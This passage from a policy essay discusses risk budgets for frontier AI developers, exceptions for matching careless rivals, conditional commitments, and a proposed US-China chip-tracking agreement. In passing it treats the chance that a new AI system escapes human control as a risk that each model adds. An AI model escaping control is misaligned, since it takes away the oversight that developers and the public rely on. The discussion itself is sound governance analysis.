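If the four careful developers match the careless one, total risk rises by 0.32 points, more than three times the risk the careless developer imposes. Even if the four used their position at the frontier to make the fifth completely safe, the total would be 0.40, up from 0.18. The case for matching must therefore depend on the influence that careful companies might have in later years, which nobody can measure, although a developer can always claim it.

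The case is better for misuse, because a second unprotected model adds little once criminals have the first. Losing control over a model is different, because each new system brings its own chance of escaping. This suggests a much narrower exception than the ones the companies wrote:

> If the risk office finds that the public can already obtain a dangerous capability from another model, it may reduce the charge for releasing a model with the same capability. The reduction ends when the other model is no longer available. The reduction never applies to the risk of losing control, and no developer's allowance may rise by more than half.

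The risk office would often lack the facts, because a foreign company may not reveal its safeguards. The office would then depend on intelligence agencies or on the domestic companies that want the exception. It would also struggle to end the exception, since a model that anyone can download stays available indefinitely.

Conditional commitments avoid some of this because they do not suspend anything. The commitments in the Carnegie primer depend only on what a developer's own model can do, so a rival's behaviour does not excuse breaking them. According to the primer, they were meant to appeal to both sides, because people who expected dangerous models soon would get safeguards and people who did not would have to do little more than run tests. But a company that keeps such a promise alone bears the whole disadvantage of waiting, which is why the exceptions appeared.

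A rival's conduct can also be a reason to tighten a risk budget. In its current policy, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better than its own and no more expensive to adopt, though it will not necessarily delay a model to do so. A regulator could make this binding by requiring every developer to adopt such a safeguard within six months. Developers could also sign a cap that takes effect only when companies with, say, 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI have signed. No company would then have to be the first to comply, though the signatories would still need to agree on what happens if one of them leaves.

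None of these arrangements stops the fifth developer, and only governments could do that. Anthropic writes that outside bodies governing all the relevant developers would probably be the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry, and that countries should harmonise their standards. It adds that developers under a shared regime would not need to protect their models from one another.

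Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want an agreement led by the United States and China. They do not propose a risk budget, because they think a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable and that no regulator knows how to make superintelligence safe. But their estimates show the limits of a purely national cap. An American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere might gain a couple of years. Their agreement would therefore track chips worldwide and ban anyone from keeping more than 16 leading chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

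Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. The agreement would also be easier to loosen than it looks. The United States and China would be the first members of the council that runs it, and Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changing it, so that it can adapt quickly. That would also let the two governments raise the threshold together when both found it inconvenient, much as France and Germany helped each other in 2003.

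Either government might also break the agreement on its own. Patell and Guest doubt that fear of damaging its reputation would restrain a country that expected AI to give it overwhelming power, and they add that a later government may not share the intentions of the one that made the promise. They put more hope in steps that would make the promise difficult or impossible to break, although many of these depend on technology that does not exist yet. For a risk budget, the closest available step is probably to put the chips where foreign inspectors can see them, because a government that wanted to break the cap would first have to send the inspectors home.
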